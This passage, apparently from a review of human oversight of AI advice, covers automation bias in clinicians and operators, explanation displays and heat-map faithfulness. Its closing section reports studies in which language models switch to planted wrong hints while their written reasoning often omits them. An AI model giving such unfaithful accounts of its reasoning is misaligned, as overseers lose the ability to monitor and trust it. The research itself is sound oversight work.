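With ordinary explanations, people caught very few errors, even though the explanation exposed each one. Forcing more than tripled the figure but left it well below what people managed without AI. Forcing also seems to have lowered accuracy on the questions the AI got right. A quarter of the suggestions were wrong, so the averages imply a fall from roughly 72 to 67 per cent on those questions. Overall accuracy hardly changed. In most safety-critical jobs, catching more of the AI's errors would be worth that loss.

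Participants also found the forcing designs more complex, and those who trusted the AI more tended to do worse when it was wrong. On the full task, which also required choosing the best replacement, forcing significantly improved results on wrong suggestions only for people who enjoy effortful thinking. The experiment found no significant difference among the three designs, so it is weak evidence for deciding first in particular.

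In the heart-sound trial, physicians who made their own judgement before seeing the AI's answer did not perform better. Neely reports that in the last block they were right 52 per cent of the time, against 65 per cent for those who saw the AI's answer first. The trial had only 48 physicians, so some of that gap may be chance. The result is not enough to conclude that cognitive forcing does harm, but a hospital cannot assume that it helps.

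The difference between the two tasks might explain the results. Rice on a plate is easy to recognise, and about half the participants without AI found the right ingredient on the questions the AI got wrong. Forcing gave people a chance to use knowledge they already had. Heart sounds are harder to interpret, and in the last block the visual cues were misleading. A physician who commits early to a judgement based on such a cue may then defend it, though the published figures do not establish that this happened.

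In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues had 70 US physicians diagnose written cases with a customised version of OpenAI's language model GPT-4. Physicians who saw the AI's analysis before answering scored 85 per cent, and those who answered before seeing it scored 82 per cent, a difference that was not statistically significant. But on the final diagnosis and next steps, which matter most to the patient, those who saw the AI's analysis first scored 8.9 points higher (95 per cent confidence interval 1.1 to 16). The trial provides little evidence about how well physicians catch an AI's mistakes, because the researchers planted no errors and the AI alone averaged 87 per cent, so following it closely usually helped.

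The study does show that an AI's second opinion can lose its independence when the system sees the physician's answer first. Physicians who judged first pasted their answers into the system along with the case. In a sample of 58 cases, the AI's list included all three of the physician's initial diagnoses 48 per cent of the time under this arrangement, compared with 3 per cent when the AI went first. The physician's answer sometimes influenced the model even though its instructions were to disregard it. A physician who has made a mistake could then take the AI's agreement as confirmation. Designers can avoid this by having the AI generate its analysis before it receives the physician's.

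### Erroneous advice from language models

A language model's advice usually includes reasons, so a wrong recommendation can come with a fluent argument for it. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial, held in Pakistan between June and August 2025, that tested whether AI-trained doctors can resist such advice. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* gives further details. The 44 physicians had completed a 20-hour course in AI literacy. They worked through six fictitious cases and could consult ChatGPT (GPT-4o) if they wished. One group received error-free suggestions, while the other received suggestions into which the researchers had inserted clinically significant errors.

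Physicians who received the flawed advice had significantly lower scores for diagnostic reasoning. About 70 per cent of each group consulted the chatbot. Physicians who did not consult it could not have been affected by its errors, so the effect on those who did was probably larger than the difference between the groups. All the physicians had taken a training course, which may have helped somewhat, but the trial had no untrained group for comparison. The errors still affected trained physicians, which suggests that training alone may not be enough to prevent automation bias in hospitals.

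Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, gave 72 AI-trained physicians six cases with optional recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. Three of the recommendations contained planted errors. Some physicians also saw a two-part warning, which gave ChatGPT's general accuracy on benchmark tests and a rating for the individual recommendation, shown as a number and a traffic light. The rating averaged the judgements of three language models from different families. Physicians who saw the warning scored 7.6 points higher than those who saw the recommendations alone (95 per cent confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

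This is encouraging, and the warning worked from evidence outside the system, showing the physician where to be suspicious without explaining how ChatGPT had reached its answer. A red light may be easier to act on than a heat map because it needs little interpretation. However, Qazi and colleagues planted the errors themselves, and there was no particular reason for other models to make the same ones. Models trained on similar text may well share natural errors, and the light would then stay green. The trial also tested the two halves of the warning together, and an overall score does not separate errors caught from good advice accepted.

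Physicians do sometimes catch a language model's natural errors. In the trial by Everett and colleagues, the AI's output described a patient as having a fever. One physician replied that the case did not mention one, and the AI's next response acknowledged that the recorded temperature of 99.6 °F was too low to count. The physician could check the stated reason against the case notes in a few seconds. This single exchange is weak evidence, but the clinicians in Jabbour's study had nothing as easy to check in their heat maps.

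### Would the results hold in a hospital?

As Everett and colleagues point out, real diagnosis involves taking a history, examining the patient and choosing tests, while a vignette supplies the findings. Doctors on a ward can also order another test, ask a colleague, or think again when the patient does not improve on antibiotics. The experiments did not give participants these chances to recover from bad advice. But participants know they are being studied and have fewer distractions than doctors on a ward, who may also never have collected the fact that would expose the AI's mistake.

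Since these differences pull in opposite directions, the fall in accuracy caused by a biased model on a real ward could be larger or smaller than 11.3 points. Wrong advice lowered performance among general clinicians with X-rays, radiologists with mammograms and physicians with written cases, so it would probably do so in hospitals too. *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour* used a more realistic test, in which physicians examined mannequins in a simulation suite, with an experimenter playing the nurse, before prescribing treatment for six patients with sepsis. When the researchers piloted these cases, doctors agreed with their ratings of which advice was safe or unsafe 93 per cent of the time, so the ratings themselves were open to some dispute.

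The errors in these experiments were also far more common than a hospital would tolerate. Half of the AI-assisted vignettes in Jabbour's study used a biased model, the heart-sound AI ended up wrong every time, and about a third of the mammography AI's suggestions after the opening set were wrong. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI and clinical reasoning, cautions against generalising the mammography figures to practice because that AI was simulated.

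This is a strong objection to any claim that AI makes doctors worse on average. On Jabbour's central estimates, a model without explanations would improve overall accuracy if fewer than about 20 per cent of cases were of the biased kind. With heat maps, the threshold would be about 33 per cent, although both figures are very uncertain. But an average can hide who is harmed. If the bias concerns age, the errors fall on patients over 80, while everyone else benefits.

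The same objection does not explain why so many doctors failed to detect the faulty system, because frequent, gross errors should be easier to notice than rare, subtle ones. In the heart-sound trial, 30 of the 48 physicians did not report a decline even after the AI had become wrong every time. Nearly everyone would probably miss a gradual drop in accuracy from 90 to 85 per cent, although a slower failure would also have given the physicians more time to learn how the system usually behaved.

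The remaining objection is that Jabbour's explanations were poor. Heat maps have known flaws, and Harvard Medical School's *Approach to Demystify Black Box AI Not Ready for Prime Time* reports that they underperform human clinicians. Radiologists might also have understood them better than the clinicians in the study did. Jabbour counters in The Hospitalist that the researchers had made the model's flaw obvious, with the model "completely focused" on areas unrelated to the disease, and had expected clinicians to notice.

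Her answer is only partly convincing, because a flaw obvious to someone who designed the model may not be obvious to a doctor looking at coloured vertebrae. A line of text reading "Patient's apparent age raised this score most" might have worked better, but the study did not test one, so it does not show that explanations in general fail. However, the ingredient list in Buçinca's experiment was in plain words, and only 8 per cent of answers were right when it exposed an error. Those participants were laypeople with little at stake, so the comparison with doctors is loose. Even so, it is reason enough for a hospital to test an explanation on its own doctors, including cases where the AI is wrong, before relying on it as a safeguard.

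## Experiments in which explanations helped people reject wrong advice

Heat maps did little to stop doctors from following a biased model. Explanations have done more to help people reject wrong advice in some simulated control tasks and, most clearly, in a set of maze experiments. But researchers often call an explanation successful when people make better use of advice overall, which can happen even if they don't reject more of the wrong advice.

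### Supervising uncrewed vehicles

Many of these experiments simulate a military job in which one person manages several uncrewed vehicles, such as drones, boats and ground robots, while software recommends which to send on each mission. Designers often decide what to display with the help of a model that Chen and colleagues published at the US Army Research Laboratory in 2014. The model, called Situation Awareness-based Agent Transparency, has three levels:

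- Level 1: what the system is doing and what it is trying to achieve.
- Level 2: the reasoning behind its recommendation.
- Level 3: what it expects to happen if the person follows the recommendation, and how uncertain it is.

The levels match the three parts of situation awareness. A systematic review, *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance*, describes a simulator that displayed all three levels with small symbols. A battery indicator gave the vehicle's status, and a number on a map waypoint gave its goal. A clock showed that the software was prioritizing time, and a red box beside it showed a predicted delay. A pale red border marked an uncertain event.

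Every experiment in that review added each new level of information to the ones below it. Participants at Level 3 therefore saw all three levels, so researchers cannot attribute an improvement there to the predictions alone.

Mercado, Rupp and colleagues (2016), in *Intelligent Agent Transparency in Human–Agent Teaming for Multi-UxV Management*, gave participants eight missions at each of three levels of transparency. The software recommended a first-choice and a second-choice plan for each mission, and in three of the eight its first choice was wrong. Participants used the advice more accurately when the display showed more information, without taking longer or reporting a heavier workload, according to *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* (2024), a paper on a later experiment with a similar task.

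In the later experiment, 131 students each completed 200 missions. For each one, they had up to 25 seconds to choose between two vehicles by comparing travel time, fuel use and how easily others could spot each vehicle. The weight of each factor varied between missions, and conditions such as rain could change a vehicle's scores. The software recommended one of the vehicles and was right 75 per cent of the time. A basic display showed how much weight the software gave each factor. A full display, covering all three of Chen's levels, also showed which vehicle the software rated better on each factor. It included bar graphs of the calculated scores, with a symbol for each condition the software had taken into account.

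Suppose vehicle 1 scores 40 and vehicle 2 scores 45, and lower scores are better. Rain on vehicle 1's route adds 15 to its score, so vehicle 2 is the right choice, but the software leaves out the rain and recommends vehicle 1. With the full display, a participant can catch the error by noticing that the map has a rain symbol on vehicle 1's route and the bar graph has none. With the basic display, the participant has to add 15 to 40 and compare the result with 45.

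| | Basic display | Full display |
|---|---|---|
| Right advice accepted | 86% | 91% |
| Wrong advice rejected | 72% | 73% |
| Average time for a correct decision | 11.7 seconds | 10.7 seconds |
| Workload, as rated by participants from 1 to 10 | 4.5 | 4.2 |

According to the formula for joint accuracy, the full display raised the share of correct decisions from 82.5 to 86.5 per cent. Almost all of the gain came from participants accepting correct advice they would otherwise have rejected. Over 1,000 missions, these rates imply that needless overrides would fall from 105 to about 68, while errors let through would fall only from 70 to about 68.

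Before the main missions, the students had practised without the software and chosen the right vehicle about 83 per cent of the time. When the software gave them wrong advice, they chose correctly 73 per cent of the time, even with the full display. The practice missions may have been easier, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that wrong advice still reduced their accuracy somewhat.

*Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* uses measures from signal detection theory to separate two effects of the full display. Participants became better at telling right advice from wrong, which should have led them to reject more of the wrong advice. They also became more willing to agree with the software, which cancelled the expected increase in rejections. Under the standard model behind these measures, participants would have rejected about four percentage points more of the wrong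 advice if they had not become more willing to agree.

The most recent attempts to repeat the benefit have had weaker results. *Adaptable Automation Transparency* (Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues, 2025) reports two experiments on nearly the same task, with 73 and 88 students and software that was right 80 per cent of the time. In both, the full display led participants to accept more of the right advice, but it did not significantly improve their rejection of wrong advice or their overall ability to tell the two apart. The paper also pools these results with those of four earlier experiments on the task. Across all six, participants with the full display accepted more right advice, decided faster, had a lower workload and trusted the software more, but they were no better at rejecting wrong advice.

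These experiments also tested letting users choose how much detail to see, a form of the customisation that EASA would allow. Participants asked for the full display on about 40 per cent of missions, more often when a mission looked difficult. About a fifth of participants never asked for it. Having the choice did not improve accuracy over either fixed display.

Two earlier experiments, by groups that included some of the same researchers, had different results. In an experiment by Bhaskara and colleagues (2021), as summarised in the 2024 paper, people with more transparent software rejected less of its wrong advice. Gegoff and colleagues (2023) told participants how reliable the software was before each block of missions. More transparency helped participants reject wrong advice when they knew that reliability was low, but not when they knew that it was high. The 2023 result is discouraging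 for safety-critical work, where nobody would knowingly install a tool that is often wrong. It may also help explain Mercado's more favourable findings, since the software in that study was wrong in three missions out of eight, which gave people good reason to look closely.

### A maze and the cost of checking it

*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022) argues that many explanations fail because using them to check the AI's answer takes nearly as much effort as working out the answer, as when a person has to compare a bar graph with a map. It proposes that people weigh the effort and likely benefit of doing the task alone, checking the AI's answer, or simply trusting it. An explanation therefore reduces over-reliance when it makes checking easy enough to be worth the effort.

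They tested this in five experiments with 731 people recruited online. Each participant looked at a maze with four exits and had to say which one could be reached from the start. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80 per cent of the time, about as often as people working alone were. For some participants, the computer also highlighted the AI's route through the maze. Whenever the suggested exit was wrong, the highlighted route passed through a wall.

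In the first experiment, highlighting the route made no difference to over-reliance in easy mazes (10 by 10 squares) or medium ones (25 by 25). In hard mazes (50 by 50), people who saw the route accepted fewer wrong suggestions than people who saw only the suggested exit, and were more accurate overall. The researchers had predicted a benefit in the medium mazes too.

A second experiment presented the same route as written directions ("left, up, right, up"). These contain everything needed to check the answer, but the reader has to trace them through the maze one step at a time. People given the directions accepted more wrong suggestions than people who saw the highlighted route, and about as many as people given no explanation.

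To illustrate the account with invented times, suppose a hard maze takes 90 seconds to solve, and checking whether a highlighted route crosses a wall takes 12. If one route in five fails, a person who checks every route and solves the maze only when the route fails spends an average of 12 + 0.2 × 90 = 30 seconds per maze.

| Maze and explanation | Solving it alone | Checking the route, and solving the maze if the route fails |
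|---|---|---|
| Easy, highlighted route | 5 seconds | 4 + 0.2 × 5 = 5 seconds |
| Hard, highlighted route | 90 seconds | 12 + 0.2 × 90 = 30 seconds |
| Hard, written directions | 90 seconds | 75 + 0.2 × 90 = 93 seconds |

Highlighting the route does not reduce the work in the easy maze, but it cuts the work by two-thirds in the hard maze. Written directions make checking the hard maze slower than solving it from scratch.

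Trusting the AI takes no time but gives the wrong exit in one of every five mazes. Checking the highlighted routes in five hard mazes takes 150 seconds and avoids that one error. Participants earned $4 for 20 minutes, so 150 seconds of their time was worth 50 cents. On these figures, someone who cared only about money would not check if the bonus were one cent per correct maze, and would be indifferent if it were 50 cents.

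Vasconcelos and colleagues used those two bonuses in their fourth experiment. People accepted fewer wrong suggestions when a correct answer earned 50 cents than when it earned one cent. But money cannot have been the only motive, because the highlighted routes had already reduced over-reliance in the first experiment, which paid no bonus. In *AI-Assisted Safety Assessment*, a paper on nuclear safety reviews, Stein (2026) cites experiments in which people who felt personally accountable made fewer errors of both omission and commission. Merely having to follow a procedure did not have the same effect.

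Higher stakes do not always improve decisions. In *The Impact of Transparency and Decision Risk on Human–Automation Teaming Outcomes*, Loft, Bhaskara and colleagues (2023) studied both the consequences of a wrong decision and the amount of information displayed. Tatasciore and colleagues also tested the effect of stakes in their first vehicle experiment, where a mistake on a "high-risk" mission cost participants more of their bonus. Participants were no more accurate on those missions and no more likely to ask for the full display.

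The last maze experiment asked people how much pay they would give up to have an explanation. In medium mazes, they valued the highlighted route about 19 credits (just under two cents) more than the written directions. This difference is small, but it is consistent with the error rates.

This is good evidence that over-reliance is partly a choice, and that a designer can change it by changing the work involved. It is weaker evidence of how large the benefit would be in a control room. The participants were not specialists, little depended on their answers, and the researchers had made the explanations perfect, so that every wrong suggestion came with a visible fault. Participants could also find everything they needed to settle the question in the picture, whereas a controller looking at a proposed clearance cannot see the wind at the aircraft's altitude or know what the pilot is about to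 report.

### Explanations that let a person verify the answer

Fok and Weld go further in *In Search of Verifiability*, arguing that an explanation helps someone decide on a case only to the extent that it lets them verify the AI's answer. They compare the highlighted route to the certificate of a hard computing problem, such as colouring the points of a network with three colours so that no two connected points match. Finding a colouring may take an enormous search, but anyone can check a finished one by looking at each connection once.

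Whether an explanation lets a person verify an answer depends on the question as well as the display. Fok and Weld imagine a maze with three reachable exits, where the task is to find the nearest one. A highlighted route to the AI's chosen exit shows that the exit can be reached, but not that it is the nearest. Showing routes to all three exits would let a person compare them. Fok and Weld predict this but have not tested it.

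The same distinction applies to the conflict tool. A line showing that an aircraft will pass 6.1 miles behind another helps the controller judge whether a ten-degree turn is safe. To judge whether the turn is better than a climb, the controller would also need the same information about the climb. If the controller's job is only to stop unsafe clearances, one line may be enough.

Most explanations give reasons for an answer without proving it. For example, an AI might wrongly classify a film review as positive and highlight the phrases "special effects wowed me" and "theme was engaging". Both phrases are positive and appear in the review, but a reader who checks only the highlights will miss the last sentence, which calls the film terrible. If asked where Einstein was born, the AI might answer "Ulm" and highlight the sentence in a trusted encyclopaedia that says so. This explanation is also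 highlighted text, but here the highlight is enough to verify the answer.

An explanation that cannot prove an answer right may still reveal a serious flaw, as when a system diagnoses lung cancer from a mark outside the lung. Fok and Weld give two reasons why this seldom helps enough. An AI can be wrong for a plausible reason, as with the film review, so the explanation shows no flaw. It can also be right for a bad reason, and the person may then reject a correct answer. A person who avoids that mistake still has to solve the problem from the beginning, so the explanation saves no time.

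To support the argument, they list 29 tests of AI explanations from earlier studies. In 21, the explanation did not let people verify the AI's answer, and people with AI did no better than the person or the AI alone, whichever was more accurate. In five, people could verify the answer using the explanation, and they did better with AI than either did alone. Four of these five involved answering questions with written reasons people could check, and the fifth was the maze task. In the remaining three, people with AI did better than either alone although the explanation did not allow verification, but they also did so when they saw only the AI's answer and its confidence.

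Fok and Weld already knew the results when they decided which explanations allowed verification, which made a striking pattern easier to find. They also set a demanding standard. An explanation that helped people catch 40 per cent of the AI's errors instead of 20 would count as a failure if the AI alone was still more accurate than the person and AI together, though a safety manager might be glad to have it.

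People also don't always verify an answer when they can. In the food experiment by Buçinca and colleagues, people rarely caught the AI's mistakes, although the explanation exposed each one. The full display in the vehicle experiments likewise contained what participants needed to find the software's errors. Verification seems necessary for this kind of explanation to work, but predicting whether people will verify an answer requires the cost-benefit account.

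Further evidence counts against explanations that people do not check. Bansal and colleagues (2021) gave people AI advice on classifying the sentiment of reviews and on logic questions from a law school admission test. People and the AI were about equally accurate on these tasks. According to Vasconcelos and colleagues' summary of this line of work, explanations made people more likely to accept the AI's answer whether it was right or wrong, and when it was wrong, people did worse than they would have with no AI. Explanations written by humans had the same effect, so poor machine-written explanations cannot be the whole cause. Vasconcelos and colleagues suggest that the reviews were too easy for an explanation to save any effort, and that the explanations for the logic answers were too hard to follow.

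Vasconcelos and colleagues cite an experiment in which uninformative explanations raised people's trust in a recommender system nearly as much as real ones did. This suggests that an explanation can make a system look competent even when people don't read it closely.

The large meta-analysis that Guo and colleagues cite found no average benefit from explanations. This is roughly what one would expect if most of the explanations it covered resembled those in Fok and Weld's list, and it does not contradict the maze result.

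### What makes a wrong recommendation easier to catch

A person can catch a wrong recommendation only by comparing it with information that does not share the error. In the maze, that information is the walls shown on the screen, which do not depend on the AI, and in the vehicle task it is the map. In the heading-change example, the turn and the predicted separation of 6.1 miles are both based on the same wrong speed, so the assumed speed is the only figure the controller can check against the pilot's report.

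Even with this comparison, controllers can use the display to find some errors quickly but not to rule errors out. A route that crosses no walls proves that the AI chose the right exit, but a correct speed does not prove that a clearance is safe, because the wind estimate may be wrong or the tool may have missed a third aircraft. Fok and Weld think this limitation is usual outside the laboratory.

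Showing people the software's confidence ratings has had mixed results for a related reason. In the 2024 vehicle experiment, about half the participants also saw whether the software was "highly" or "somewhat" confident. They rejected 74 per cent of wrong recommendations marked "somewhat" and 64 per cent of those marked "highly", but they also rejected more correct recommendations when confidence was lower. The two effects roughly cancelled out, and people who saw the ratings were no more accurate than those who did not.

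McGuirl and Sarter (2006) found that confidence ratings did protect pilots from bad advice about ice on the aircraft. The 2024 paper points to a difference in how informative the ratings were. In the icing study, low-confidence advice was right only 25 per cent of the time, so a pilot who rejected all of it would usually have been correct. In the vehicle experiment, "somewhat confident" advice was right 60 per cent of the time, so rejecting all of it would have done more harm than good. A busy person can rely on a warning without further checking only if the advice it flags is usually wrong.

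Lack of time limits what anyone can verify. Tatasciore and colleagues note that in earlier vehicle studies, more transparency did not make up for the harm done by high time pressure or a competing task. An overseer may also need time to understand the situation before any explanation makes sense. Saghafian and colleagues cite research on automated cars in which drivers needed about 27 seconds to recover from another task before taking back control. A controller who has been busy with the other side of the sector may spend the twenty seconds available for a clearance finding the two aircraft and working out where they are heading. Even a label that takes three seconds to read would not help until the controller had done this.

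People seem to benefit more from a display once they have experience with the task. In the second experiment by Tatasciore and colleagues, the full display made no difference for students who used it in their first block of 50 missions, but students who used it in their third block were faster and better at telling right advice from wrong, presumably because they had learned where to look. A test that lasts an afternoon could therefore underestimate how much a display would help trained operators, although after months of good advice those operators might also have stopped looking at it.

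Fewer studies have tested professionals in realistic simulators. The 2024 vehicle paper cites van de Merwe and colleagues (2024) on ship navigation and Skraaning and Jamieson (2021) on nuclear plant control, and reports that expert studies of this kind generally found that transparency improved performance. This is encouraging because the tasks are much closer to real operations than choosing between two drones. But performance can improve because people accept more correct advice, as happened in the vehicle experiments, so this finding does not establish that navigators or reactor operators caught more errors.

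In separate research on people monitoring ships from shore, which Saghafian and colleagues review, experienced operators were better at assessing a situation, held back from unnecessary interventions and coped better when several alarms sounded at once. A novice who sees a ship's planned course may be able to say what the ship will do, but judging whether a careful mariner would do the same takes knowledge that isn't on the display.

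Expertise is only a partial defence, however. Stein describes cockpit simulations in which pilots shut down an engine because of a false automated alert, although they had said beforehand that they would not. They knew the right answer in principle, but at that moment they lacked either the time to check or a sufficient reason to think they needed to.

How an error appears on the screen may matter as much as these other factors. In the vehicle task, many errors appeared as a missing symbol, and people are poor at noticing what is absent. In the maze, the error was a line through a wall, which anyone who follows the route can see.

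In their third experiment, which used hard mazes, Vasconcelos and colleagues made the fault even more obvious. For 15 participants, the part of the route beyond the crossed wall appeared in blue, and none of them accepted a wrong suggestion. Each saw only about three wrong suggestions, so the true rate may be somewhat above zero, but no other display in the maze experiments did as well. For another 16 participants, the route stopped at the wall. They accepted fewer wrong suggestions than people who saw no route, but not clearly fewer than people who saw the ordinary highlighted route.

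A designer cannot simply copy the blue line, because software can colour the route beyond a crossed wall only if it can detect the crossing, and a real tool that could detect it should not recommend the route. This approach is more useful when a second program can test the first one's output. For example, a simple calculation of separation, using the latest radar speeds, could check each clearance that a neural network proposes and mark any failures in red. Developers would probably suppress those clearances instead. The controller would then see fewer errors, but the remaining ones would be those that neither program could detect, such as a climb that an aircraft cannot make because its pilot has just reported engine trouble over the radio.

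## Whether an explanation matches how the AI reached its output

In the maze experiments, every wrong suggestion came with a visible fault. A real system's wrong answer may not, because the system can reach it for one reason while its display shows another that looks sound.

Suppose a classifier for chest X-rays has learned that images from portable scanners, which hospitals use for patients too ill to leave their beds, often show pneumonia. It responds mainly to a mark the scanner leaves in the corner, but the heat map colours the lower left lung. A doctor who sees the map thinks the classifier found something in the lung, whereas without it she would know that she had no idea what the classifier used. *Advances in artificial intelligence for brain imaging and computer-aided diagnosis*, a literature review, warns that maps can highlight large anatomical structures while the classifier is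 using scanner artefacts elsewhere.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that 80 per cent of the classifier's pneumonia findings are right, and that the colour falls on the lungs 95 per cent of the time whether the finding is right or wrong. Seeing colour on the lungs then leaves the chance of pneumonia at 80 per cent. But if the doctor assumes that the colour falls there for only 20 per cent of wrong findings, she will calculate the chance as 95 per cent, and she may skip a test she would otherwise have ordered. Babic and colleagues, quoted in Health Exec's *Explainable AI’s pros ‘not what they appear’*, call this false impression of understanding "ersatz understanding".

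Whether an explanation is faithful, meaning that it matches how the AI reached its output, is separate from whether it helps a person judge that output. Suppose a neural network proposes a turn for an aircraft, and a separate program calculates that the aircraft will then pass 6.1 miles behind another. A controller can use that figure to judge whether the turn is safe, even though it isn't why the network chose the turn. A printout of every calculation inside the network would be completely faithful, but no controller could use it to judge the turn.

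### How software computes a heat map

The simplest heat maps are gradients. A classifier turns an image x, which is a long list of pixel values, into a score S for each diagnosis. The gradient

E(x) = ∂S / ∂x

gives the amount by which the score would change if each pixel changed slightly. Software then colours the pixels with the largest values.

Grad-CAM, a widely used method, works on regions instead of pixels. An image network has a coarse grid near its output, and each cell contains values for how strongly the network has detected various features. Grad-CAM gives each feature a weight equal to the average gradient of the diagnosis score with respect to that feature. In each cell, it multiplies each feature's strength by its weight and adds the results. For example, if a cell has two features with strengths 3 and 1, and their weights are 2 and −1, its value is 5. Grad-CAM then sets negative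 values to zero and stretches the grid over the image.

One of the networks that Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026) tested in *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?* had a grid of 10 by 10 cells for an image of 320 by 320 pixels. Each cell covered 32 by 32 pixels, which is too coarse to outline a small nodule. In networks of this design, before Grad-CAM removes the negative cell values, the values add up to a fixed multiple of the diagnosis score, apart from a constant. The map shows where the evidence for the score lies, but it is not an independent check on whether the score is right.

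### The randomisation test

A heat map can look convincing even if it hardly depends on the model. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, devised a test for this:

1. Compute the map for an image with the trained network.
2. Replace the learned weights in the layer nearest the output with random numbers, and compute the map again.
3. Do the same to the next layer down, and continue until the network retains nothing it learned.
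4. Measure how closely each new map resembles the original.

A network with random weights cannot recognise anything, so if its map still resembles the trained network's map, the latter cannot have been showing what the network had learned. In a second test, the researchers shuffled the labels of the training images and trained a network to memorise the shuffled labels. It scored over 95 per cent on those images and no better than chance on new ones. They then compared its maps with those of a network trained on the correct labels.

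Plain gradients and Grad-CAM passed both tests. Guided backpropagation, a variant of the gradient method, failed. Its maps hardly changed however many layers the researchers randomised, and they looked much like the output of an edge detector, a simple program that traces outlines without any training. Another method, integrated gradients, still showed the outline of a bird after the researchers randomised several layers, although the positive and negative values no longer matched the original. Someone judging the map by eye could have mistaken it for a genuine explanation.

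*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) later found that these results depend on the task. Guided backpropagation passed when the images contained several objects and only one of them determined the label. A method that fails the original test may therefore still be informative on other images.

Some newer methods have the same problem that Adebayo and colleagues found. *Classification of Foot-and-Mouth and Lumpy Skin Disease in Cattle* tested one of them, LeGrad. Randomising the last block of the network changed the predicted disease for between a third and two-thirds of the images, yet LeGrad's maps still had a correlation above 0.93 with the originals. The paper calls passing this randomisation test "a weak guarantee", because a map can depend on the trained network and still miss the disease.

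### Heat maps and radiologists' markings

Ridley reports in *Solving the 'black box'* that all seven heat-map methods Saporta and colleagues tested in 2022 did worse than radiologists at locating ten conditions on chest X-rays. Chapagai and colleagues later used markings from the same project to check Grad-CAM heat maps. The hottest point on the map fell inside the marked area for 57.5 per cent of findings with a conventional image network and 38.1 per cent with a vision transformer, a newer design. Radiologists who marked a single point hit the area 88.8 per cent of the time.

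These comparisons do not measure faithfulness directly. If a network bases its answer on the scanner's mark, a faithful map should highlight that mark rather than the lung. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026), a study of breast scans, points out that a map can also overlap a tumour because of the structure of the image.

A more direct test hides parts of the image and records whether the answer changes. *Attention Without Grounding* (Sadanandan and Behzadan, 2026) applied this test to medical models that answer written questions about X-rays. The study divided each image into 256 patches, hid them one at a time, and compared the results with the models' heat maps. For three versions of Google's MedGemma, the correlation was slightly negative on one set of X-rays and slightly positive on another, so the coloured regions were a poor guide to what had affected the answer. Another model,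 LLaVA-RAD, gave the same answer without the image 99.1 per cent of the time, so its heat map would show a doctor evidence the model had barely used. Two conventional X-ray classifiers passed the study's other checks, so the result doesn't extend to every heat map.

An overseer also needs to know whether a map helps identify wrong answers. Chapagai and colleagues trained two networks on X-rays from one US hospital and tested them there, at Stanford and at two hospitals in Hanoi. Each network made 303,768 decisions. Between 47 and 66 per cent of the findings flagged were false, depending on the network and the site. For each flag, the researchers measured how strongly the map's colour was concentrated on the chest. They scored how well this measure separated correct flags from false ones, on a scale where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

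At the original hospital, the conventional network's maps scored 0.48 and its confidence scored 0.65. In Hanoi, the maps scored 0.62 and confidence scored 0.69. Adding the map measure to a warning system based on confidence raised the system's score by at most 0.011. In Hanoi, it made the conventional network's warnings worse, because concentrated maps were more likely to accompany correct flags there, whereas they had been slightly more likely to accompany errors at the original hospital.

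These maps had passed the randomisation test, which showed that they depended on what the network had learned, but they still did not reveal its mistakes. Chapagai and colleagues explain that a confident false alarm comes from strong apparent evidence of disease, which is located in the chest just as it is when the finding is right.

However, their measure is crude because it leaves out which part of the chest the colour covered, which a radiologist would notice, and no radiologists took part. In *Explainable active reinforcement deep learning improves lung cancer detection from CT images*, three radiologists read 912 images with Grad-CAM. Their accuracy rose from 96.7 to 99.9 per cent, and they took about a quarter less time. But they had already read the same images without it, which could account for much of the improvement. Studies with readers are also scarce. *Explainable artificial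 intelligence in medical ultrasound*, a review, found only three studies that evaluated whether explanations were clinically useful.

### The written reasoning of language models

Many language models write a series of steps, called a chain of thought, before they answer. Readers can easily take this text for a record of how the model reached its answer.

In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether a model's written reasoning reveals what influenced its answer. They planted hints in multiple-choice questions and, when a hint had influenced the answer, checked whether the reasoning mentioned it. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25 per cent of these cases and the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 in 39 per cent. Reasoning that left out the hint tended to be longer than reasoning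 that mentioned it, so length is not a sign that an explanation is complete.

Young repeated the test with 12 models that anyone can download, using 498 questions and hints that always pointed to a wrong answer. One hint was a claim that a Stanford professor favoured the answer, and another was a claim that the model had chosen it in an earlier conversation. The models switched to the hinted answer in 10,276 cases and acknowledged the hint in their reasoning in 69.7 per cent of those cases. The rate ranged from 39.7 to 89.9 per cent across models. The models acknowledged the professor's opinion in 53.9 per cent of cases and the supposed earlier answer in 35.5 per cent.

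The figures depend heavily on how the test is run and judged. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8 per cent in Young's test, nearly twice its score in the earlier one, probably in part because Young's hints were more explicit. A second automated method of judging the same cases raised the overall rate from 69.7 to 82.6 per cent. But in every version of the test, models often omitted something that had changed their answer.

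People who read only the final answer are even less likely to see the hint mentioned. Using a rougher keyword count, Young found that about 87.5 per cent of the reasoning texts mentioned the hint, but only 28.6 per cent of the final answers did. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93 per cent and zero.

Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues (2026), in *Faithful or Just Plausible?*, tested commercial models on 100 medical exam questions. When they added a wrong hint, such as "Hint: The correct answer is option B", ChatGPT-5 chose the hinted answer 74 per cent of the time, Claude 4.1 Opus 80 per cent and Gemini 2.5 Pro 85 per cent. Without hints, each model answered at least 86 per cent of the questions correctly. Claude's explanations mentioned the wrong hint about half the time, and the other two models' explanations almost never did.

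The same researchers also blanked out the parts of each question that the model's reasoning had relied on, one step at a time. Only about 10 per cent of these deletions changed the answer. This is weaker evidence, because a patient often has several signs of the same disease, and a model that used all of them could reach the same diagnosis with one missing.

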